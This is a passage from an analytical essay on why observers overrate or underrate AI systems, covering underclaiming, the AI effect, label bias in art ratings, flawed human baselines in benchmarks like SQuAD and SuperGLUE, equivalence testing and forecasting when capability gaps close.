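The earlier cases suggest three other causes: weak tests, observers' ignorance of the signs that reveal a machine, and range-equalising bias in ratings. The table shows which causes would lead observers to rank systems correctly but misjudge how good they are, and where each explanation fails.

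| Cause | Correct ranking, wrong level? | Fits best | Fails to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaws carry little weight | Yes | Newman's adventurer | The critics of *Final Fantasy*, who noticed the flaws, and the AI faces that people judged alongside real ones |
| Overreaction to news | Yes, if the system beats expectations | Public claims that a gap has closed | GPT-3's readers, many of whom hadn't heard the news, and AI faces that still fooled people years later |
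| The label "new" | Only if the new system really is better | Impressions at a product launch | Every blind test |
| A weak test | Yes | Microsoft's translations and Tacotron 2 | Newman's adventurer, and the GPT-4o articles that some readers caught and others missed |
| Not knowing what gives a machine away | Yes, if the improvement removes a flaw that people know | GPT-3, GPT-4o and the StyleGAN2 faces | Translation errors that professionals caught only in whole articles |
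| Range-equalising bias | Yes | The voices of 2013 | Forced-choice results, which involve no scale |
| Mistaking easier work for faster work | No | METR's programmers | Pictures, voices and texts, which people judged without working with the system |

Most of the well-documented cases come from weak tests or from observers not knowing what signs to look for. A weak test can also explain why the error appears just after a big improvement, as with Microsoft's translations. Not knowing the signs explains the timing less well, because it may leave people fooled whether or not the system has just improved, as has happened with StyleGAN faces.

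The two theories about attention and news have less direct support because they concern impressions that people form outside experiments and seldom write down. Viewers of rendered portraits leaned toward answering "photograph" almost as strongly for the older, cruder ones as for the newer ones, which counts against both theories.

Different causes may also affect different people in the same case. A weak test can explain the scores Microsoft's raters gave in 2018, while overreaction to news may have influenced people who read the announcement. Many of those readers probably had only the public translation services to compare the new system with.

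## When observers underrate AI instead

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) argued that researchers who study language models often underrate AI, even though they see each improvement first. Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, used "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems seem much less capable than they are.

### Old failures cited against new systems

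One of his examples involves a valid 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which showed that a simple program could alter passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, so that they fooled leading AI systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one set of altered passages. By 2019 a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 on the same set. But a 2020 award-winning paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

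Such delays are common because it takes time to analyze a system's weaknesses. Bowman picked ten papers at random from those analyzing language models at a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which came out in 2018. The typical paper appeared almost three years after the model it studied. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a later model that works with much the same software, got 96% right. Readers of that literature would be comparing the newest systems' successes with the failures of much older ones.

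Some tests contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models do badly however capable they are. Bowman points out that someone could build such a test against a careful human, since people disagree about many of the answers. One paper nevertheless cited low scores on such a test as evidence that language models ignore negation.

Researchers also applied a philosophical argument too broadly. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if meaning is a relation between words and the world outside language. But the argument has no bearing on how well a system will translate or answer questions, and later papers cited it as though it did.

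Bowman chose most of his examples to illustrate his point, and ten papers are a small sample, so he showed that underclaiming happened but not how common it was. He also agreed that people overclaim, and named Microsoft's 2018 announcement about translation as an especially clear case. But he had good reason to treat the two errors differently, because developers try to preserve a system's successes in the next one and fix its failures, which makes an old failure a poorer guide to a new system than an old success. He therefore asked researchers who report a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was meant to trick the model.

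### Experts whom AI overtook

Experts can also underrate AI by expecting too little of the next few years. In 2009 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said on a podcast that for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. He returned to the remark in December 2023 in *On being wrong about AI*, where he admits that he should have taken more seriously the chance that AI would put civilization on a new course within about a decade.

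He partly defends himself by noting that hardly anyone foresaw how much neural networks would improve from about 2012, and that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict it. He thinks his mistake was to put the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change. He had believed he was being radically uncertain, but in practice he assumed that things would stay much as they were. In the comments, Misha Belkin added that experts had thought they understood machine learning theory reasonably well, and that it had seemed to rule out such progress.

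Mathematicians have had to revise their views much faster. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who follows AI closely, judged that models were at about the level of contest problems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* calls this view obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

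Litt also made a bet in March 2025, giving AI a 25% chance of writing a paper at the level of the best mathematicians by 2030. A year later he expected to lose, according to New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026). But events given a 25% chance should happen about one time in four, so losing one bet wouldn't prove that he underrated AI.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised even more people. The hypothesis is a conjecture that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line, and it is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude to try to prove it. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that Claude soon gave up, but proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End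 of Mathematics*, an essay on Schneier on Security, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had verified it by computer by the next day. Shortly before the announcement, the central estimate for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, and assumes they expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested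 2050 only a month earlier, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

Tao's earlier prediction was more accurate. In 2023 he thought AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* says he was right. Hindsight affects which of these stories people retell, so the stories show that experts can badly underrate AI, but not how often they do.

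### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop seeing a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it. The usual example is chess, which people long treated as a test of intellect. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many attributed the win to brute calculation. Aaronson similarly describes colleagues who accept that language models might automate most office work, but think this would show more about how tedious the work is than about how powerful AI is. After the Riemann proof, Häggström came across the suggestion that the problem had perhaps been easier than expected.

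Such reactions are sometimes right. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but could do little besides play chess. Anyone who had believed that only a generally intelligent machine could beat him was right to conclude that winning at chess meant less than they had thought.

Observers are wrong to downgrade a task merely because a machine has done it. If chess takes no intelligence, grandmasters don't show any by playing it, and few people would accept that. Someone could reasonably reply that people need intelligence for chess and machines don't, because machines play it differently, but that requires evidence about how the machine works.

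Someone who decides that a problem was easy should also accept that other problems may be easier than they seem. Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of AI, conceded that the Riemann hypothesis might have been easier than expected, but replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too.

Naming a test in advance makes it easier to tell a correction from an excuse. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk, who thought it had been fair to ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to suit it. Yudkowsky argued that the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it beforehand as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

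Mark Srednicki set another test in a 2023 comment on Aaronson's post. Starting from elementary facts alone, an AI would have to find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, a result about how common primes are. Alpöge says the Riemann proof contains an astounding amount of mathematics, so it doesn't meet Srednicki's condition, and Srednicki could say so without changing his test.

Unlike photorealism, intelligence has no fixed standard, so it is hard to tell whether people have lowered their opinion of the machine or raised their standard for intelligence. The evidence for the AI effect is also mostly anecdotal, and it compares remarks by different people at different times. To test the effect properly, researchers would need to ask the same people what they count as intelligence before and after a machine masters a task.

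### Ratings with and without the word "AI"

Experiments that change only the label on a work provide firmer evidence of underrating. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 149 people 30 AI-made paintings and randomly labelled each one as human-created or AI-created. The AI label lowered ratings of liking by 0.17 standard deviations, beauty by 0.22, profundity by 0.47 and monetary worth by 0.61.

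Some of this is reasonable, because someone who values the effort behind a painting may pay less for one that a program made in seconds. But people also misjudge features that a label can't change. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 randomly labelled images and found the same images less bright and less colorful when the label credited AI.

The size of the penalty varies a good deal. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments and found a moderate effect on how meaningful people consider a work and small effects on how it looks to them and how much they enjoy it. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people and stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij adds that many studies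 presented AI as an independent artist, which may provoke more hostility than presenting it as a tool the way artists really use it. In one experiment covered in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), only people who considered creativity uniquely human showed the bias.

The results for writing are less consistent. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found no meaningful effect when 1,383 Americans each read a short piece by ChatGPT, but a small effect when 1,342 read its poems. By June 2024 the same team had run 16 experiments with 27,000 participants. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers learned that AI was involved.

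*Know Your Author* (2026) reports no significant effect for short fiction. The study's roughly 250 readers gave stories an average of 4.72 when they were labeled as human-written and 4.52 when they were labeled as AI-written, a drop of about 4%. A study that small could easily miss a 6% effect.

When pictures aren't labeled, people often prefer the AI's. In the 2025 paper *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues showed 127 participants 50 pairs of pictures, each with a lesser-known painting by a famous artist and an image in a similar style generated by DALL·E 2. Participants significantly preferred the AI images. Another 137 people, who knew that one picture in each pair was artificial, identified it slightly more often than chance. The researchers had selected the AI images by hand and avoided the painters' famous works, so the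 result doesn't show that DALL·E 2 could match the painters' best work.

People can enjoy AI pictures and still think poorly of AI art, because they tend to assume that humans made the pictures they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures and were asked to choose a favorite. People called their own favorite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Of those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, compared with 60% of those most positive about it. At every level of opinion about AI art, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture that they thought a person had made.

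These people named a favorite only after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen from those they had already decided were human. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Participants also rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

People usually learn from a product launch both that something is new, which tends to raise their ratings, and that it is AI, which tends to lower them. None of these experiments tested the two labels together, so it is unclear which would have the stronger effect.

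### What separates the two errors

One possible explanation is that observers judge a system by the surface quality of its output. They may overrate a system when polished output hides its flaws, as with GPT-3's grammatical but often illogical stories. Crude mistakes may also hide a system's abilities and lead observers to underrate it. In 2023, Srednicki commented that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply, but blunders in arithmetic turned out to be a poor guide to what language models could do in mathematics.

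But many of GPT-3's readers both overrated how human its writing was and underrated what AI could do. People who credited their favorite AI pictures to humans may have made the same two errors.

Observers who don't update their opinions will underrate systems that keep improving. Suppose an observer correctly rates a system at 50, on a scale where human quality is 100, and systems gain 10 points a year. If the observer doesn't look again for three years, that rating will be 30 points too low. An observer who was too impressed at first and said 70 would be right after two years and 10 points too low after three.

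The outdated citations Bowman describes fit this explanation. So do the mathematicians who, according to Quanta Magazine, had dismissed AI models as too error-prone and tried them only after the Olympiad results. The programmers in METR's study don't fit it, because they still overrated their tools after weeks of using them. People seem to underrate AI when their information is old, and holding an opinion for a long time isn't enough by itself.

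The clearest difference is that people overrated finished work they could examine (pictures, translations and voices), whereas Aaronson and the Metaculus forecasters misjudged how fast AI would improve. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could help with a proof but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper "right now" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the following August, Aaronson (2026) noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. His earlier remark may well have been true when he made it, and a reader would have been wrong only to assume that it would stay true for long.

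Léon Dostert's 1954 forecast for machine translation was too optimistic, but forecasts can also be too cautious. Recent ones in mathematics look that way partly because AI improved so quickly in 2026.

There is less evidence that enthusiasts overrate AI while professionals who feel threatened underrate it. One of the ten problems, on quantum parallel repetition, was close to work that the computer scientist Henry Yuen did as a graduate student and still counts among his proudest. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes complicated feelings about the result, but he opens with "Wow" and doesn't play it down.

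The label penalty also appears where no one's career is threatened. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a similar bias in AI models, which favored literary passages labeled as human-written. And in the DALL·E 2 experiment, people who were more interested in art and knew more about it were no less likely to prefer the AI images. But Yuen is one person, and the university participants in the DALL·E 2 experiment had only a moderate interest in art. A better test would show the same pictures, with and without labels, to illustrators who fear for their jobs and to equally skilled ones who don't.

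## What a human-level benchmark score does and does not show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so the score depends less than a first impression does on how impressive the system seems. But benchmark designers usually pick questions that existing systems get wrong, since they learn little from a test that every system passes. A new system that fixes those failures can score as well as people do and still fail at things the designers had no reason to test. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of general ability makes the same mistake as a viewer who sees flowing hair and overlooks the other flaws.

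### The 2018 headlines about reading

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a clear example. Crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions for it about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). A system has to find the phrase in the paragraph that answers each question. This was harder than many earlier tests, which offered multiple-choice answers or asked for a single missing word, and the researchers' own program did far worse than people.

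Less than two years later, Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that a system from the Chinese company Alibaba had scored 82.44, compared with 82.304 for people. Microsoft's system scored 82.650. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) examined CNN's report that they were. But Microsoft's technology chief said computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do, according to O'Brien's *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018).

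The test had 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points was about 13 questions. A different set of 9,533 similar questions could easily have moved either score by 0.8 points.

The headlines also relied on the less forgiving of SQuAD's two measures. Exact match gives credit only when an answer is identical to a reference answer, apart from punctuation and words like "the". Most of the people's "errors" were differences over where a phrase should begin or end, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The other measure, F1, gives partial credit:

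*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "monsoon trough", a four-word answer containing both words has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2. Its F1, which combines the two, is 0.67, but its exact-match score is zero. Lecture slides from Stanford (2019) describe F1 as more reliable than exact match. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first machine score above the human F1 to September 2018, eight months after the headlines.

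The scoring put people at a further disadvantage. A system could match any of three reference answers, while the human score came from comparing one worker's answer with the others. In Full Fact's example, a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. A machine that answered "Edinburgh" would have received full marks for matching one of the reference answers.

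The workers earned $9 an hour and had a recommended pace of 24 seconds per question. Yoav Goldberg, a language-technology researcher quoted by Full Fact, explained that the human score was meant to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people can read. The score also depended heavily on the method. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measured human F1 on SQuAD differently and got 80.7, compared with the official 90.5. A lead of 0.14 points can't settle who reads better when two estimates of human performance differ by almost ten points.

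Researchers already knew of failures that the test didn't cover. Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), the experiment that Bowman saw cited against newer systems, appeared six months before the headlines. Its distracting sentences cut the average F1 of 16 systems from 75 to 36. Every question in the test also had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could pick whichever phrase looked most relevant without checking that it answered the question.

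To test for this, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. A strong type of system that had scored 85.8 on the original test, about five points below people, scored 66.3 on the new one, 23 points below people. It had been trained on unanswerable questions, and a program that never gave an answer would have scored 48.9. The result shows that a system could score near human level on the first test and still do much worse than people when some questions had no answer. The system wasn't Alibaba's or Microsoft's, so the result doesn't show exactly how those would have done.

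### Faults in the human baseline

Problems with human baselines went well beyond SQuAD. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which people ranked only eighth overall. The table shows five of the ten tests, with the highest score that any of the five leading systems achieved on each.

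| Test | People | Best system | Questions people answered | Another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | Errors in the answer key |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | 81.8 | 89.6 | All 166 | Contradictions in the answer key |
| ReCoRD (reading news) | 91.7 | 96.4 | All 10,000 | Pay of $3.60 an hour |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | Disputed answers in the key |
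| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | No majority vote, unlike most of the tests |

The human score of 89% on BoolQ comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points. The true human score could be anywhere from 83% to 95%, and the best system's 92.4% falls inside that range.

Some of the answer keys contained errors. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, it is bad to wash your hair with it. In the key for one MultiRC question, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked incorrect. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may learn the quirks of the key, while a person who answers correctly loses marks.

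Other questions have no clear answer. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen whether "line" means the same thing in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". Fourteen said no and 11 said yes. The answer key lists "yes" as correct.

These faults mostly make people look worse than they are. But Declerck and colleagues concede that a bad comparison doesn't prove people were still better than the systems. Nobody had run the tests that would settle the question.

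Benchmarks still report human baselines poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit. Time can matter a lot in such tests, as it did for the people who judged AI photographs in 2024.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials in which judges choose between a machine's output and a person's, and they prefer the machine's in 45. The usual 95% interval for the true rate is

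*0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100)*

or about 35% to 55%. This includes 50%, so the difference is not statistically significant, and under the definition of parity that Microsoft used for translation in 2018 the machine has passed. But the interval also includes 36%, which would mean that judges prefer the person's work almost two times out of three. The study is too small to tell a tie from a clear defeat.

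An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting any data, the researcher decides how large a difference would matter. If a preference rate between 45% and 55% would be close enough for the purpose, the researcher claims equivalence only when the whole interval lies inside those limits. (Statisticians generally use a 90% interval for this, which is slightly narrower, but the reasoning is the same.)

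| Preferred the machine | Trials | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100 | 35–55% | No | No |
| 45% | 1,000 | 42–48% | Yes | No |
| 49% | 1,000 | 46–52% | No | Yes |
| 49% | 20,000 | 48.3–49.7% | Yes | Yes |

The result in the top row is inconclusive. The study in the bottom row is so large that it detects a difference too small to matter. A weak study makes parity harder to claim under the equivalence rule, so a researcher who hopes to announce parity has a reason to run a large and careful study.

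The limits are a practical judgement. A company choosing a voice for its phone line might accept a preference rate of 40%, while a publisher replacing its translators might not. Evaluators have to set the limits before they see the results, because afterwards they can easily choose limits that fit.

### Best and dependable performance

A score can also mislead because it doesn't show how often the system would repeat a correct answer. A model's best performance, meaning what it achieves in at least one of several tries, can exceed its dependable performance, meaning what it achieves every time.

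Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. Kelly and colleagues put every question to each of 18 models six times, then used the results to calculate how each model would do on 16 answers per family, four per version.

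| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29 points behind on the stricter measure, although about four of those points came from refusals to answer.

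Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its mistakes were mostly on a few questions it nearly always got wrong. Asking it the same question again would have revealed very little, but changing the details revealed more. For the 18 models together, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time, and the rest from questions it missed only sometimes.

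The study does not show that people are more dependable than the models, because people saw only one version of each task, once. They got 90.8% right, less than the top five models, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only tasks that at least three of four people solved and that some earlier model had failed. If people made errors at random, one person would get all four versions right about 68% of the time. Their errors probably aren't random, so that figure is only a rough guide, and nobody knows whether people would beat the models' 86%.

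People and models also made different mistakes. Across all the tasks the team considered, people were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on those about calculation and following rules. The order was reversed for the models, and visual errors made up 73% of their wrong answers. People and models can therefore get the same total score with very different abilities, which may be why a model that outscores people overall still surprises them with errors such as miscounting mugs.

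Which score matters, the best or the dependable one, depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A system that finds a valid mathematical proof once in 100 tries is very useful if a computer can reject the other 99. A system that reads the labels on medicine bottles has to be right every time, unless someone checks every label.

### Questions to put to a parity claim

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, proposed in a 2019 essay for The Gradient that when a system is said to beat humans, readers should ask "which humans, and how much better?" The cases of translation, speech, images and text suggest further questions.

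- Who were the judges, and could they recognise the flaws that matter? Experienced editors caught machine-written articles that other readers couldn't tell from human ones.
- How much could they see or hear? A sentence may need the rest of its article, and a spoken reply may need the question before it. Judges also need enough time, and preferably a human example to compare.
- Who set the human baseline? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It is also worth asking whether they answered the same questions as the machine and had a reason to try hard.
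- Who chose the samples, and how many did they throw away?
- Did the system have to succeed more than once? *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models changed their answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the wording changed but the meaning didn't.
- If the result was a tie, how large a difference could the test have missed?

A narrow enough claim can be true even if the answer to one of these questions is unsatisfactory. For example, "Crowd workers couldn't tell these 50 clips from recordings" may be true.

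### Moving goalposts

Developers can fairly reply that no system will ever satisfy critics who keep adding conditions, and the history of reading tests gives them some support. Machines passed the human exact-match score on SQuAD in January 2018 and the human F1 score in September. By then a version with unanswerable questions had appeared, and machines passed people on that too, ten months after it appeared. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* recounts that Samuel Bowman helped create another set of tests, GLUE, because he thought computers still weren't very good at understanding text. By 2023 the human score ranked 23rd on GLUE.

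Making a test harder can be fair. Adding unanswerable questions, for example, exposed a real weakness, which developers then fixed. It is unfair to use the new test to deny what a system achieved on the old one, or to refuse to say what result would be enough.

Developers and sceptics can avoid this by agreeing in advance on who will judge, what the judges will see, which people will set the baseline, how many trials to run and how large a difference would matter. If the system passes, sceptics have to accept the claim that was tested, and any further test is about a different claim. The agreement also binds developers. If everyone had settled on F1 in 2016, Alibaba and Microsoft couldn't have claimed victory in January 2018, and sceptics would have had to concede it that September.

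The criteria can stay fixed, but the questions have to change because developers may train their systems on public questions, deliberately or not. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private.

They also call the level of reliability that people expect "a moving target", and think it will eventually cover mathematics and programming problems that are hard for people. Raising the standard this way is sensible for improving a product, but missing a standard that most people would also miss doesn't show that a system falls short of human performance.

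Agreeing on a test beforehand doesn't make it a good test of the broader ability. If people had agreed in advance to use SQuAD's F1, a human-level score would have shown only that machines could pick phrases out of Wikipedia paragraphs at least as well as hurried crowd workers. Machines could do that by late 2018, but headlines that January had claimed much more.

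## Forecasting when a capability gap will close

An agreed test can settle whether a machine has caught up with people, but a translator choosing a career, or a studio signing a five-year contract with voice actors, has to estimate beforehand when that will happen. The estimate depends on how far the machine still has to go and how fast it is improving. Someone who has just seen a salient improvement may underestimate the remaining distance. Their forecast will then be too early if they have the speed right, but forecasters often misjudge the speed too.

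### How long earlier claims took to come true

The table tracks three well-known claims. A strict test here means a blind test that includes real or human-made examples and gives judges a fair chance to notice the flaws that matter.

| Claim | First prominent claim | First strict test that machines failed | First strict test that a machine passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-made people look real | 2001, publicity for *Final Fantasy* | 2016, rendered portraits mixed with photographs | 2022, close-up faces from StyleGAN2 |
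| Machines translate Chinese news into English as well as professionals | March 2018, Microsoft | 2018, whole articles judged by professional translators | Not yet |
| A machine reads a sentence aloud as well as a person | December 2017, Tacotron 2 | December 2017, paired comparison in the same paper | 2022, NaturalSpeech |

Researchers ran strict tests of translation and speech systems within months of the claims of parity. Systems took about five years to pass such a test for speech and 21 years for faces, and translation systems still haven't passed one after more than eight. It is therefore worth waiting a few months for someone to check a new claim of parity when the developers have published their system's output.

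The dates are less certain than they look. The publicity for *Final Fantasy* promised photorealistic people but didn't quite claim that they would fool anyone, and the film showed whole figures moving and talking. The faces that passed in 2022 were close-up still images that someone had checked for flaws. For translation, "not yet" mostly reflects a lack of tests. The 2025 competition left out Chinese to English, but its professional raters preferred a machine for English to Chinese. Machines might therefore well pass today if somebody tested them.

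Averaging the delays would not give a useful rule. The two finished cases took 21 and 5 years, an average of 13, but they are in the table because the claims were premature, which makes the average too high. Microsoft's claim for NaturalSpeech held up from the start, so its delay was zero. On the SQuAD reading test, machines passed the fairer of the two human scores eight months after the headlines. Adding those two cases brings the average below seven years. Leaving out translation makes the average too low, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

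Collections of old forecasts have similar problems. The predictions that people still quote make the whole field look as optimistic as its boldest members, and some may not be genuine. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions about AI to their original sources. A much-quoted 1970 article in *Life* magazine has Marvin Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Some researchers were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. But in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

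### What an underrated gap does to the date

If a system improves at a steady speed, the forecast is a simple division:

*years left = remaining gap ÷ points gained per year*

A system that is 30 points short of human quality and gains 10 points a year will catch up in three years. An observer who is too impressed by the system and thinks the gap is only 10 points will expect it to catch up in one.

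Progress may also slow down as the remaining flaws become rarer. A forecaster might then assume that the gap halves at regular intervals. Such a gap never reaches zero, so the forecaster has to decide how small a gap to ignore:

*halvings needed = log₂(remaining gap ÷ gap small enough to ignore)*

If a gap counts as closed at 2 points, the real gap of 30 points needs log₂(15), or about 3.9, halvings to close, while the 10-point gap that the impressed observer sees needs log₂(5), or about 2.3. If the gap halves once a year, the observer's forecast is about 1.6 years too early. A stricter target would lengthen both forecasts but leave this error unchanged, because anyone who sees a third of the real gap leaves out log₂(3), or about 1.6, halvings.

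Underestimating the speed of progress can offset underestimating the gap. In the steady case, if the impressed observer expects only 5 points of progress a year, the forecast becomes two years, which is closer to the true three. At 3⅓ points a year, it would be exactly right, by luck. The speed can also change after the forecast. If the system starts gaining 40 points a year, the real gap of 30 points closes in nine months, and a forecast of one year turns out to be too cautious even though the observer overrated the system.

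The two errors can also compound. In the earlier example of overreaction, an observer mistakes a year's rise from 50 to 70 for a rise from 50 to 90. This observer sees 40 points of progress and 10 to go, and so expects human quality in three months. The system actually gained 20 points and has 30 to go, which would take 18 months at the same speed. Someone who overrates every system by 20 points makes a smaller forecasting error. That person also sees only 10 points to go but correctly sees 20 points of progress, and so expects human quality in six months.

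### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778), asking them to predict when AI would reach particular milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The speech milestone required a system to read a passage aloud so well that an expert listener couldn't tell the recording from a voice actor's.

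The dates in the table are medians for the first two surveys, which Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a passage aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Short clips fooled ordinary listeners, but longer passages remained unproven |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | Probably reached by 2025 |
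| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | AI had solved famous open problems |

Researchers answering the second survey in the summer of 2022 still put the speech milestone about five years away, even though Google had reported a near-tie between Tacotron 2 and a professional speaker more than four years earlier. Microsoft also claimed human-level speech in 2022.

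The survey's respondents weren't necessarily out of date, because the milestone was harder than anything the companies had claimed. The companies' claims concerned single sentences judged by ordinary listeners, while the survey asked about a whole passage judged by an expert. Commercial voices have since passed for actors in short clips, but in the 2026 study of customer-service calls, listeners usually picked out the human. Neither study shows whether the milestone has been met, because neither tested a whole passage read aloud. The 2016 forecast of 2026 may turn out to be slightly too early, but it was reasonable.

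The predicted dates for translation are easier to judge. In 2025, machines beat the human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that included one, and the people who wrote those translations were presumably better than untrained bilinguals. If so, the prediction of 2023 was a little early, and 2027 is too late.

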